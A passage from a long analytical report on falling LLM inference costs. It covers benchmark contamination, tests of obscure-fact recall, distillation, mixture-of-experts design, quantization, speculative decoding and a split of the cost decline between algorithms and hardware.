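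| Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini | About 25 months | 140× | 18× |

The pairs of models released close together match or beat the prediction, which isn't surprising for hand-picked examples. Over 25 months, the actual reduction was about an eighth of the predicted one. Xiao and colleagues report slower growth before ChatGPT, which covers part of that period, but allowing for this only lowers the prediction to about 90×, still five times the actual reduction. The number of parameters needed for that MMLU score halved roughly every six months.

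## Does an equal benchmark score mean equal ability?

Models with equal benchmark scores do not always have equal ability. Small, cheap models have caught up with earlier frontier models in mathematics and on short programming problems, but they are hardly better at recalling obscure facts than models of the same size were in 2023. Some of their gains on public benchmarks also come from training on material that resembles the test. The falls in price and size are real for the tasks that researchers measured, but a cheaper model with the same score often has a narrower range of abilities.

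### A test of obscure facts

The best evidence of a gap between scores and ability comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a paper that Bojie Li of Pine AI posted in April 2026 and later revised. Li assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from common knowledge to facts that almost no model can recall. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the third about the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the fifth about the year Eliot, Maine, was founded. About 900 of the questions come from the Wikidata database or computer scientists' publication records.

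Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by testing them on six models, ordered from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model gets it right and the third doesn't. None of the six models could answer the questions in the seventh tier, such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada).

In the revised version, a model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score follows size closely:

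accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. A model ten times larger answers about 16 percentage points more of the questions. R² is 0.91, which probably overstates the fit a little, because Li left out models that refused too many questions or that later training had damaged.

To find out whether newer models know more for their size, Li added the release date to the equation and fitted it to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

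accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

The densing law holds that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. If so, a model would score as well as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. The monthly gain in score at a fixed size, β₂, would then be β₁ × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, where β₁ is the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters. With β₁ at 0.149, Li calculates a β₂ of 0.0129, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured β₂ was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

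That interval includes zero, but it is also consistent with slow progress. A gain of 0.0033 a month would mean that factual recall per parameter doubled about every 14 months. The data therefore rule out anything close to the densing law's pace.

Google's Gemma models show the same pattern. Gemma 2 27B scores 42.8%, Gemma 3 27B scores 46.5% and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scores 47.0%. If the models had improved at the densing law's pace, the score would have risen by more than 25 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4.

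### Facts and procedures

Li explains the result by distinguishing facts from procedures. A procedure such as long addition is a short rule that covers any number of cases, so better training can fit it into fewer parameters. A fact such as a town's founding year doesn't follow from a rule, so the model has to store it. A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to record, because 2⁹ is 512. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so each such year would take up two to five parameters.

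If this is right, scores at a fixed size should rise quickly on tests of reasoning and barely at all on tests of pure recall. Li checked this with the scores that developers had published for their own open-weight models:

| Benchmark | Models | Gain per year at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.4 points |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | 1 point |
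| MMLU | 30 | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 24 points |

The order fits the theory well, though ten models are too few to support firm conclusions about SimpleQA. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond probably comes from newer models reasoning at greater length, which helps much less with recall. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, Li found that reasoning added an average of only 2.3 points on the obscure facts.

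The storage argument sets a minimum number of bits for the facts, but each parameter might be able to hold more bits than has been measured so far. Benjamin and Lawrence note that the theoretical limit for a model with 8-bit parameters is about 8 bits per parameter, two to four times the measured figures. The flat trend could also reflect what developers choose to teach, in which case small models might be able to hold more facts than they have been given. A commenter on *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* doubted that training on very obscure facts is worth the money, compared with artificial training text or practice at solving problems.

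### What the critics accept and reject

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis of the first version, and the trend stayed flat. They allowed for differences between 22 companies and between 33 model families, removed the open-weight models used to sort the questions, and changed the scoring rule. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero. The rerun matters because Li has said that AI agents produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before posting.

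But they reject Li's claim to have "falsified" the densing law. Xiao and colleagues didn't intend the law to cover recall of rare facts, and models of a given size have improved greatly on MMLU and HumanEval. In their view, Li has shown only that open models of a given size aren't getting better at these particular questions. That seems right. Some people infer from the densing law that a small new model can replace a large old one at everything, and Li's result refutes that idea but not the trend that Xiao and colleagues measured.

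They also think Li overstates the link between size and score. R² ranges from 0.78 to 0.92 depending on the scoring rule. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else in the field. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Li has since removed 89 questions, which slightly improved the fit.

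The dispute is sharper over closed models. Li uses the fitted line to estimate a model's size from its score, and the first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so many of their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative, but Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line, which increased the size estimates for the highest scorers. After restoring the negative scores and removing the flagged questions, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5. They regard the change as evidence that the method is unreliable, and don't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

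In a reply under *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li showed that GPT-5.5's estimated size ranges from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across reasonable choices of scoring rule and reference models, and conceded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

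Even that wide interval is valid only if a model answers whenever it knows the answer. When the models run without reasoning, the estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, which count the same as not knowing the answer. These estimates therefore can't show whether frontier models have shrunk. The evidence on open models is much stronger because their sizes are public.

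### How training on test material inflates the decline

Models with equal scores can differ in recall and in how they were prepared for the test. A model's training data may contain the test questions (contamination), or the model may have been tuned towards the benchmark, which includes training on similar problems or on the same answer format.

Benchmark preparation distorts the measured price decline only if newer models have had more of it than older ones. If it raised every score equally, it would also raise the score that newer models have to match. Suppose that, among models on sale at the same time, a model that scores ten points higher costs ten times as much, and that the price of a fixed ability really falls 5× a year. If extra preparation adds five points to a newer model's score, it scores the same as a model that would cost 3.2 times as much. A researcher comparing models a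 year apart would then measure a fall of 16× instead of 5×. Over three years, the same five points would raise the measured rate only to about 7× a year. The steepest published rates come from periods of months, so they are the most vulnerable to this distortion.

Few developers publish their training data, so it is hard to know how much test material a model has seen. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the data for Olmo 3, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched it for reworded versions of benchmark problems in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training, and all of the later data used to turn the model into an assistant. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, one of the densing law's five benchmarks, and for 76% of the problems from the programming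 competition site CodeForces. Developers normally use filters that look for matching strings of text, but none of the filters tested removed more than 6.5% of the reworded problems.

The effect was measured on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories, because Olmo 3 had not already seen it. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were each fine-tuned in two versions, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other with 500 of those examples replaced by reworded problems from half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, the second version of each model scored 10 to 11 points higher than the first on the other half of MuSR.

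This effect is large enough to make a model that falls slightly short appear to match the earlier one in most of the comparisons above. But subtracting ten points from every recent model's score would be a mistake. The researchers based the amount of contamination on MBPP, whose basic programming exercises have many natural equivalents online. Reworded GPQA Diamond questions are probably much rarer. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also came from the clean model getting worse during training.

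Such gains sometimes extend to other tests. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests the model had learned something useful about programming. Training on the MuSR problems didn't raise its score on a set of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on those puzzles.

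Later training can also weaken the effect of contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that continued training on fresh text reduced the score boost from test questions seen earlier. The models had well under a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for commercial models. Even if it does, the reduction would be smaller for test-like material seen near the end of training, when less fresh text follows.

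### Practice on the task matters more than leaked questions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that practice on the task distorts scores more than leaked questions do. In *Training on the Test Task* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, they fine-tuned half of a group of older models on the test task. This produced a gap like the one between newer and older models, and the gap disappeared when every model got the same further practice. They also found that newer models had no obvious advantage on two common-sense and science benchmarks in their usual format, but did have one when the same questions were put in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Leaked questions can't easily explain this difference, because the questions were the same in both formats.

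In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared two small models that Alibaba trained for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original.

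Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same practice. They first trained each model on one problem with a known answer. Next, they had it answer each of the benchmark's own questions many times and rewarded answers that matched its most common one, without revealing the correct answer. The average gap almost disappeared. The models did almost as well on questions held back from training, so they hadn't merely learned the practice questions.

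Only the versions that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 stayed ahead after all the models had practised. This matters for shrinking models because one of the close matches described earlier is between two Qwen models that DeepSeek made the same way. Distillation seems to pass on some real ability in mathematics, though the study covers only a few small models, and the originals had already specialized in mathematics.

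The 27-point gap mattered to customers, who buy a model as it is and find it less useful if it needs extra training to show its ability. The fine-tuned versions were better at these problems without further training, but Wang and Heckel's results give little reason to expect the same advantage on an unfamiliar task.

Unfamiliarity with a task can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a benchmark of hospital cases, Wang and Heckel found that models did badly without fine-tuning but reached accuracy comparable to that of doctors with it. A cheap model's poor result in a new setting therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the underlying skill.

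### Matched models on less familiar tests

A direct test is to take two models with equal scores on a well-known benchmark and compare them on something their developers are unlikely to have prepared for, such as Li's questions about obscure facts. Gemma 4 26B equalled the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but it answers only 45% of Li's questions, whereas the fitted line predicts about 62% for a typical model of Qwen3's size. Gemma matches Qwen3 on average across a broad range of skills, but it evidently has less factual knowledge.

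Prices tell a different story. Li also tested several closed models whose price declines appear in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens at release | Obscure facts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 66.3% |

GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond but scores 13 points lower on obscure facts, a gap that corresponds to a nearly sevenfold difference in size on Li's line. It even scores below GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gets 62.2%. Anyone who switched from GPT-4 to the cheaper GPT-4o mini because of its GPQA Diamond score would have got much less accurate answers about obscure facts.

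Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, came out nine months after GPT-4o and beat it on these questions at about one-fortieth of the price. It came within about two points of GPT-4 at less than a two-hundredth of the price. Recall of obscure facts therefore became much cheaper, even though the models needed to store those facts didn't get smaller. The comparison is rough, because Li may have tested later versions than those originally released, and the scoring favours models that guess over models that decline to answer.

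Mixture-of-experts designs could make knowledge cheaper without reducing the number of parameters it takes. Li found that a model's total parameter count predicts its recall better than its active count does (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Benjamin and Lawrence think those figures exaggerate the difference, but they agree that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters knows about as much as a dense model of that size. A company can therefore offer a model that knows a lot at a modest running cost. On a laptop, where memory is the limit, a web search can supply many of the missing facts.

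Results from other less familiar tests are mixed. On WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, costs fell about as fast as on better-known benchmarks, which is good evidence that the programming ability of cheap models isn't just a product of test preparation. But small models lag longer on LMArena, where users ask whatever they like, which suggests that test preparation does explain some of their benchmark performance.

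The evidence is strongest that models can now cheaply solve mathematics problems with checkable answers and short programming problems, and that small models can solve them too. Common knowledge is also cheaply available, including from small models, since Gemma 4 26B answers at least 98% of the questions in Li's two easiest tiers. The evidence is much weaker for long, unfamiliar work, because the customer-service and SWE-bench Verified results described earlier are too sparse to establish how fast its cost has fallen. A matching score on a short public test is a reason to try the cheaper model on a project that takes many steps, but not enough to assume it will do the job equally well.

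## Which technical changes let cheaper and smaller models catch up?

Developers have cut the cost of matching earlier frontier models by training small models for longer on better text, by using only a few of a large model's parameters for each token, by serving more customers with each read of a chip's memory, and by training models to reach answers in fewer tokens. Most documented gains from a single change are between 1.5-fold and tenfold. The gains don't simply multiply, because several changes lower the same part of the cost, and some are close to their limits.

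### What a token costs to produce

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. It also has to fetch the parameters, or weights, from its memory, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. Fetching and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long a step takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds a detailed model of serving costs from these quantities. A simple version is

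chip time per token = the larger of (W/b + K) / B and 2A / C

Here W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of one request's KV cache, and b is the batch size, or the number of requests the chip serves together. A is the number of active parameters, B is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, and C is the number of operations it can perform per second. The chip fetches the weights once for the whole batch, so each request's share of W shrinks as the batch grows, but K stays the same because every request has its own cache.

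Nvidia's H100 chip can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Erdil assumes it rents for $2 an hour. For two dense models stored at one byte per parameter, with so little text that the cache is negligible, the formula gives:

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fetch the weights | 2.4 ms | 21.2 ms |
| Arithmetic time per token | 0.008 ms | 0.070 ms |
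| Cost per million tokens, one request at a time | $1.35 | $11.78 |
| Cost per million tokens, 303 requests together | $0.004 | $0.039 |

When the chip processes one request at a time, it spends more than 99% of its time waiting for weights. In a batch of 303 requests, fetching the weights takes as long as the arithmetic, and the cost per token is 303 times lower than with one request. A larger batch would slow every customer down without saving money. At both batch sizes, the larger model costs 8.75 times as much as the smaller one because it has 8.75 times as many parameters.

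In practice, the cost gap on a single chip is wider, because a smaller model leaves more memory for serving other requests at the same time. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 70-billion-parameter model leaves only 10 GB for caches. A 1,000-token request needs about 0.33 GB of cache on a typical model of this size and 0.13 GB on the smaller one, so the chip can serve about 30 requests at once with the large model and about 550 with the small one. Fetching the full 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds either way, so a million tokens cost about 45 cents with the large model and 2.5 cents with the small one, an 18-fold difference.

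Companies limit this problem by splitting a large model across several chips, but the chips then lose time communicating. In Erdil's full model, which includes these delays, running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 8-bit weights on seven H100s costs $0.37 per million tokens at 99 tokens per second for each customer, nearly ten times the ideal cost in the table.

The same reasoning explains why sellers charge less for input than for output. A model can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy even for a single request. Erdil estimates that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens when the text is short, and notes that OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o followed that ratio.

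### Training small models on more text

The most direct way to lower the cost of a token is to use a smaller model, which reduces W, A and usually K. Extra training can partly make up for the smaller size. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 training tokens per parameter gave the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now go far beyond this ratio when they expect a model to get heavy use, because the Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of running the model after training.

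Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add that cost to the calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes two, so the total is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. They then look for the N and D that make this total as small as possible without changing the model's loss.

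In one example, a developer wants to match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Under the formula, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training takes 29% more computation, but processing each token in use takes 55% less, so total computation falls by 28%. On these figures, the smaller model uses less computation overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

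Commercial developers have gone far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is more than 90 times that ratio. Reasoning strengthens the case for small models, because reasoning models write more tokens for each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) introduces *Train-to-Test* scaling laws, which also count the compute used to sample several answers to each question. Under these laws, the best ratio is well outside the range that standard studies cover.

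More data can only partly make up for a smaller model, because it can't reduce the part of the loss that comes from size. With DeepMind's published constants, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match the 30-billion-parameter model in the example, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models and found that loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. They also found that formulas fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters exaggerate the benefit of data at extreme ones, so making up for a smaller model at those ratios takes more data than the formulas predict.

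### Better text and practice tasks

A model can also improve without getting larger. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 19.1% on AIME 2025 without its reasoning mode, and the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.9%. The updated 4-billion-parameter version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 47.4%. With reasoning on, the update raised the small model's score from 65.6% to 81.3%, also well above the original 8-billion-parameter model. The cost per token didn't change, though the cost per question may have risen if the new version writes longer answers.

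DeepSeek gives a larger and more recent example in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its technical report on the model that it released in September. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash was close to V4-Pro on many tests, with a third as many parameters in its main network:

| | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the main network | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Active parameters when writing | 49 billion | 16 billion |
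| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 55.2% | 42.3% |

DeepSeek credits much of this to better selection of training text. The company removed poor machine translations and text from weaker models because it judged that such text mostly repeats what the corpus already contains. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because V4.1-Flash also had 36% more training tokens and a new design. The size comparison also leaves out V4.1-Flash's 196 billion parameters in lookup tables. Counting them, it is nearly half the size of V4-Pro. The 13-point gap on SimpleQA Verified fits Li's results on obscure facts.

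Text from other models can still be useful if a program can check it. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek used AI agents to turn public software projects into practice tasks. One agent picks a starting point in a project's history and designs a task with automatic tests, and another sets up the software. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek used the same training algorithms as for V4 and attributes essentially all of the improvement from these stages to better tasks and environments. That is the company's own judgement, but it suggests that developers can keep improving a model of fixed size as long as they can generate harder problems with reliable answers.

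### Distillation

The simplest form of distillation is to fine-tune a small model (the student) on answers that a larger or more specialized one (the teacher) wrote. A richer method compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, which gives the student far more information than a single correct answer. Alibaba distilled its larger models into the small Qwen3 models, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced the cost and effort of building them.

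DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation with model size held constant. It trained its older V2.5 model in two versions, one of them on reasoning from its R1 model, and published the results in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| | Score without distillation | Score with distillation | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 31.1% | 37.4% | 718 | 783 |
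| MATH-500 | 74.6% | 83.2% | 769 | 1,510 |

The distilled model used about 9% fewer tokens per correct answer on programming but 76% more on mathematics, because its mathematics answers were almost twice as long. Distillation can let a small model match a larger one's score without making each correct answer cheaper than before. The saving comes from using the student instead of the teacher, whose tokens cost more.

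The newer DeepSeek models use distillation to combine skills as well as to shrink models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialist models for V4 in areas such as mathematics and programming. The final model then wrote its own answers, and the company used the specialists' probabilities to correct it. V4.1-Flash was distilled from more than 40 teacher models.

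In distillation, a stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested distillation during pre-training and found that even a teacher weaker than the student could help. In one comparison with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than an 8-billion-parameter one. These models are small by commercial standards, but the result is a reason to doubt that distillation will automatically improve as frontier models grow.

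### How DeepSeek-V3 reduced the work per token

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, combines three designs that lower different terms of the cost formula. The first is a mixture of experts, in which most of the model's parameters belong to many small networks called experts. For each token, a layer scores its experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and to one shared expert that processes every token, and combines the results. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the chips holding them would delay all the others. After each training step, DeepSeek therefore slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

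V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it does about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as the dense Llama 3.1 405B. It scored about the same as Llama on MMLU (88.5% to 88.6%) and higher on GPQA Diamond (59.1% to 51.1%). V3 is also five months newer, so some of its advantage may come from better training.

The saving in money is much smaller than tenfold at the speeds customers seem to want. Erdil's model puts V3 at $1.10 per million tokens and Llama 3.1 405B at $1.31, though V3 runs almost twice as fast at that price. The reason is that different tokens need different experts, so the chips still have to fetch most of the weights. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, the chance that a batch of b tokens needs any particular expert is

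1 − (31/32)^b

which is 3% for a single token, 64% for 32 tokens and 96% for 100. By the simple formula, V3 would need about 5,500 simultaneous requests before arithmetic took as long as fetching, which is 18 times as many as a dense model needs. Mixture of experts therefore benefits companies with heavy traffic the most.

V3's second design, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the KV cache. A standard model stores a set of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. V3 stores one much shorter list of numbers per token in each layer, from which it can recover the keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3's cache takes about 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.

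The difference hardly matters for a short question, but for a long document it can account for most of the cost. With 100,000 tokens of text, Llama's cache takes 52 GB, and an H100 has to fetch all of it for every new token. This fetching alone costs about $8.70 per million output tokens, and a larger batch doesn't help because each customer has a different document. Fetching V3's 7 GB cache costs about $1.20. But V3 does more arithmetic during attention, and Erdil calculates that this arithmetic can become the main cost from about 10,000 tokens of text.

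The third design is multi-token prediction. A small extra module predicts one token further ahead, and the main model checks the prediction during its next step. DeepSeek found that 85–90% of these predictions were right, so the model produced nearly two tokens each time it loaded its weights and generated text 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek has since pushed the first two designs much further. V4-Pro activates 3% of its parameters for each token, down from 5.5% in V3. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. V4.1-Flash shares each part of its main cache across several layers and stores it in 4-bit numbers, which reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's. It also keeps a small cache for the most recent 128 tokens.

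V4.1-Flash also passes most input tokens through only the first half of its layers, so it uses 8 billion active parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output. This nearly halves the computation for new input, which is useful for agents because they process far more tokens than they generate.

### Serving the same model more cheaply

A company can also lower the cost of running a model it has already trained. Larger batches offer the greatest savings in principle, as the 303-fold difference in the worked example shows, but companies that serve many customers obtained most of that gain long ago. They also have reasons to keep batches below the theoretical best size, because communication between chips takes longer as a batch grows and customers pay more for speed. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 8-bit weights, the best batch size in Erdil's model is about 110, compared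 with the theoretical 303.

Companies can also reuse work between requests. DeepSeek keeps the main part of the KV cache on disk for at least 72 hours. The discounts for stored input described earlier come from this kind of storage.

**Lower-precision numbers.** Developers used to store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantization, shrinks W and frees memory for more requests. Erdil's model gives these results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3:

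| Bits per parameter | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each customer | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.70 | 83 | 13 |
| 8 | $0.37 | 99 | 7 |
| 4 | $0.23 | 122 | 4 |

Shortening the weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost threefold and gives customers faster answers. Going from 8 bits to 4 saves less than going from 16 to 8, because shorter weights don't reduce the cost of communication between chips or of the activations (the numbers the model computes along the way), which Erdil keeps at 16 bits.

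Rounding can also make a model less accurate. DeepSeek limits the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so the model adapts to it. It stores most of V4's expert weights in 4 bits, which reduces the amount of data to fetch, but says that current chips do the resulting arithmetic no faster than with 8-bit weights. Future chips could do it about a third more efficiently.

Multi-token prediction is one form of **speculative decoding**, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. If the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the large model accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, the large model discards the rest of the draft and supplies a replacement token. The output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it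 alone, so quality does not fall.

If each token has a chance a of acceptance and the draft has g tokens, a step produces on average

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70–90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, a four-token draft yields about three tokens per step. Most of the benefit goes to speed. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while its cost actually rises a little, from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. A company that wants lower costs can keep the old speed and serve larger batches.

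The method also wastes capacity when chips are busy, because checking a token that the model then rejects takes computation that could have served another customer. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by estimating the chance that each drafted token will be accepted and checking fewer of them under heavy load. In DeepSeek's live service, V4-Flash ran 60–85% faster for each user with this system, at the same total output, than a version that already used multi-token prediction, so the gain comes on top of the earlier one.

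Another developer has reported similar benefits on different hardware, Chinese Ascend chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) tested DSpark with a 285-billion-parameter model. On mathematics and programming tests, DSpark produced 2.7 to 3.8 times as many tokens per second as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 times for multi-token prediction. Gains would probably be smaller in ordinary conversation, which is harder to predict than code.

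### Reaching the answer in fewer tokens

The changes described so far lower the cost of each token or of the model that produces it. A model can also cost less to use if it generates fewer tokens. In Erol and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o3-mini cost about two thirds less per AIME attempt than o1-mini. Token prices were the same for both, so o3-mini must have generated roughly two thirds fewer tokens. A later section covers another example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

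One way to achieve this is to make long answers costly during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = k × (reasoning tokens / reference length), up to a fixed maximum

The prompt includes an effort level between 1 and 100, and k falls exponentially as the level rises. At low effort, extra reasoning has to improve the answer considerably to be worth its penalty, while at high effort the penalty is small. One model learns to reason at several lengths that customers can choose among.

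| | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE (programming projects) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The higher setting uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. Effort levels between 60 and 80 recover most of the difference with less than half the tokens of the maximum, so the last few points take more than half the tokens.

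These effort settings also help explain how a later model can match an earlier one more cheaply. V4-Pro scored 62.7% on DeepSWE at its maximum effort. V4.1-Flash beat that score at effort 25, with a third as many active parameters as V4-Pro and far fewer tokens than it uses at its own maximum effort. A newer model that is better overall can reach an old score without its longest reasoning, and the customer saves on both the price per token and the number of tokens.

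### Which gains can developers repeat?

Numerical precision has the clearest lower limit. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrank the weights fourfold, and going to a single bit, if models could tolerate it, would shrink them at most fourfold more. Further savings on the KV cache would also be small in absolute terms. For a 100,000-token document, DeepSeek-V3's cache is about 45 GB smaller than Llama 3.1 405B's, but eliminating V4.1-Flash's main cache would free less than 0.1 GB.

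Batching, speculative decoding and shorter weights all reduce the time spent fetching weights. Once arithmetic takes longer than fetching, more of any of them saves nothing, unless the chip can also do arithmetic faster with the shorter numbers. For example, Erdil's figures show a threefold saving from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, but a company that has already filled its batches can't count on that saving as well.

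Mixture-of-experts designs have no such fixed lower limit, and the share of parameters that DeepSeek's models use for each token has kept falling. But each further reduction requires either more total parameters, which take more memory, or smaller experts that do less computation. Training for longer brings diminishing returns and is eventually limited by the supply of good text.

Better training text, practice tasks and training methods have no known limit of this kind. They reduce the number of parameters and tokens a model needs for a given score, and developers can improve them again with each generation, at least for skills such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Recall of obscure facts remains an exception. Reasoning models still write thousands of tokens to reach answers that are often only a few words long, so there is considerable room to shorten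 their working.

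## How much of the decline comes from algorithms and how much from hardware?

Better models and software have probably done more than cheaper hardware to lower the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. For 2024 and 2025, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3× yearly decline in cost to algorithms, 1.4× to hardware, and the rest to price competition. Their figure for algorithms is what remains after they account for the other two factors, so any error in those affects it. Newer measurements also suggest that chips' performance at running AI agents has improved much faster than the study's hardware figure implies.

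### The MIT decomposition

The method relies on open-weight models. Any company can host one, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper rival. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect open-model prices to follow the cost of running the models, whereas closed-model prices can also fall because developers accept thinner margins. They fit a separate cost trend for open models on the price-performance frontier and divide it by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30%. With F for an annual reduction factor, the steps are

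hardware = 1 / (1 − 0.30) = 1.43

algorithms = F(open models) / hardware

competition = F(all models) / F(open models)

On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3× a year for all models on the frontier and 4.6× for open ones. That gives 4.6 / 1.43 = 3.2× for algorithms and 5.3 / 4.6 = 1.15× for competition. The three factors multiply to the total, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total:

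ln 5.3 = 1.67 = 1.17 (algorithms) + 0.36 (hardware) + 0.14 (competition)

Dividing each term by 1.67 gives its share. The same steps work for the mock AIME, where the cost fell 11.7× a year for all models and 4.7× for open ones:

| | GPQA Diamond | Share | Mock AIME | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
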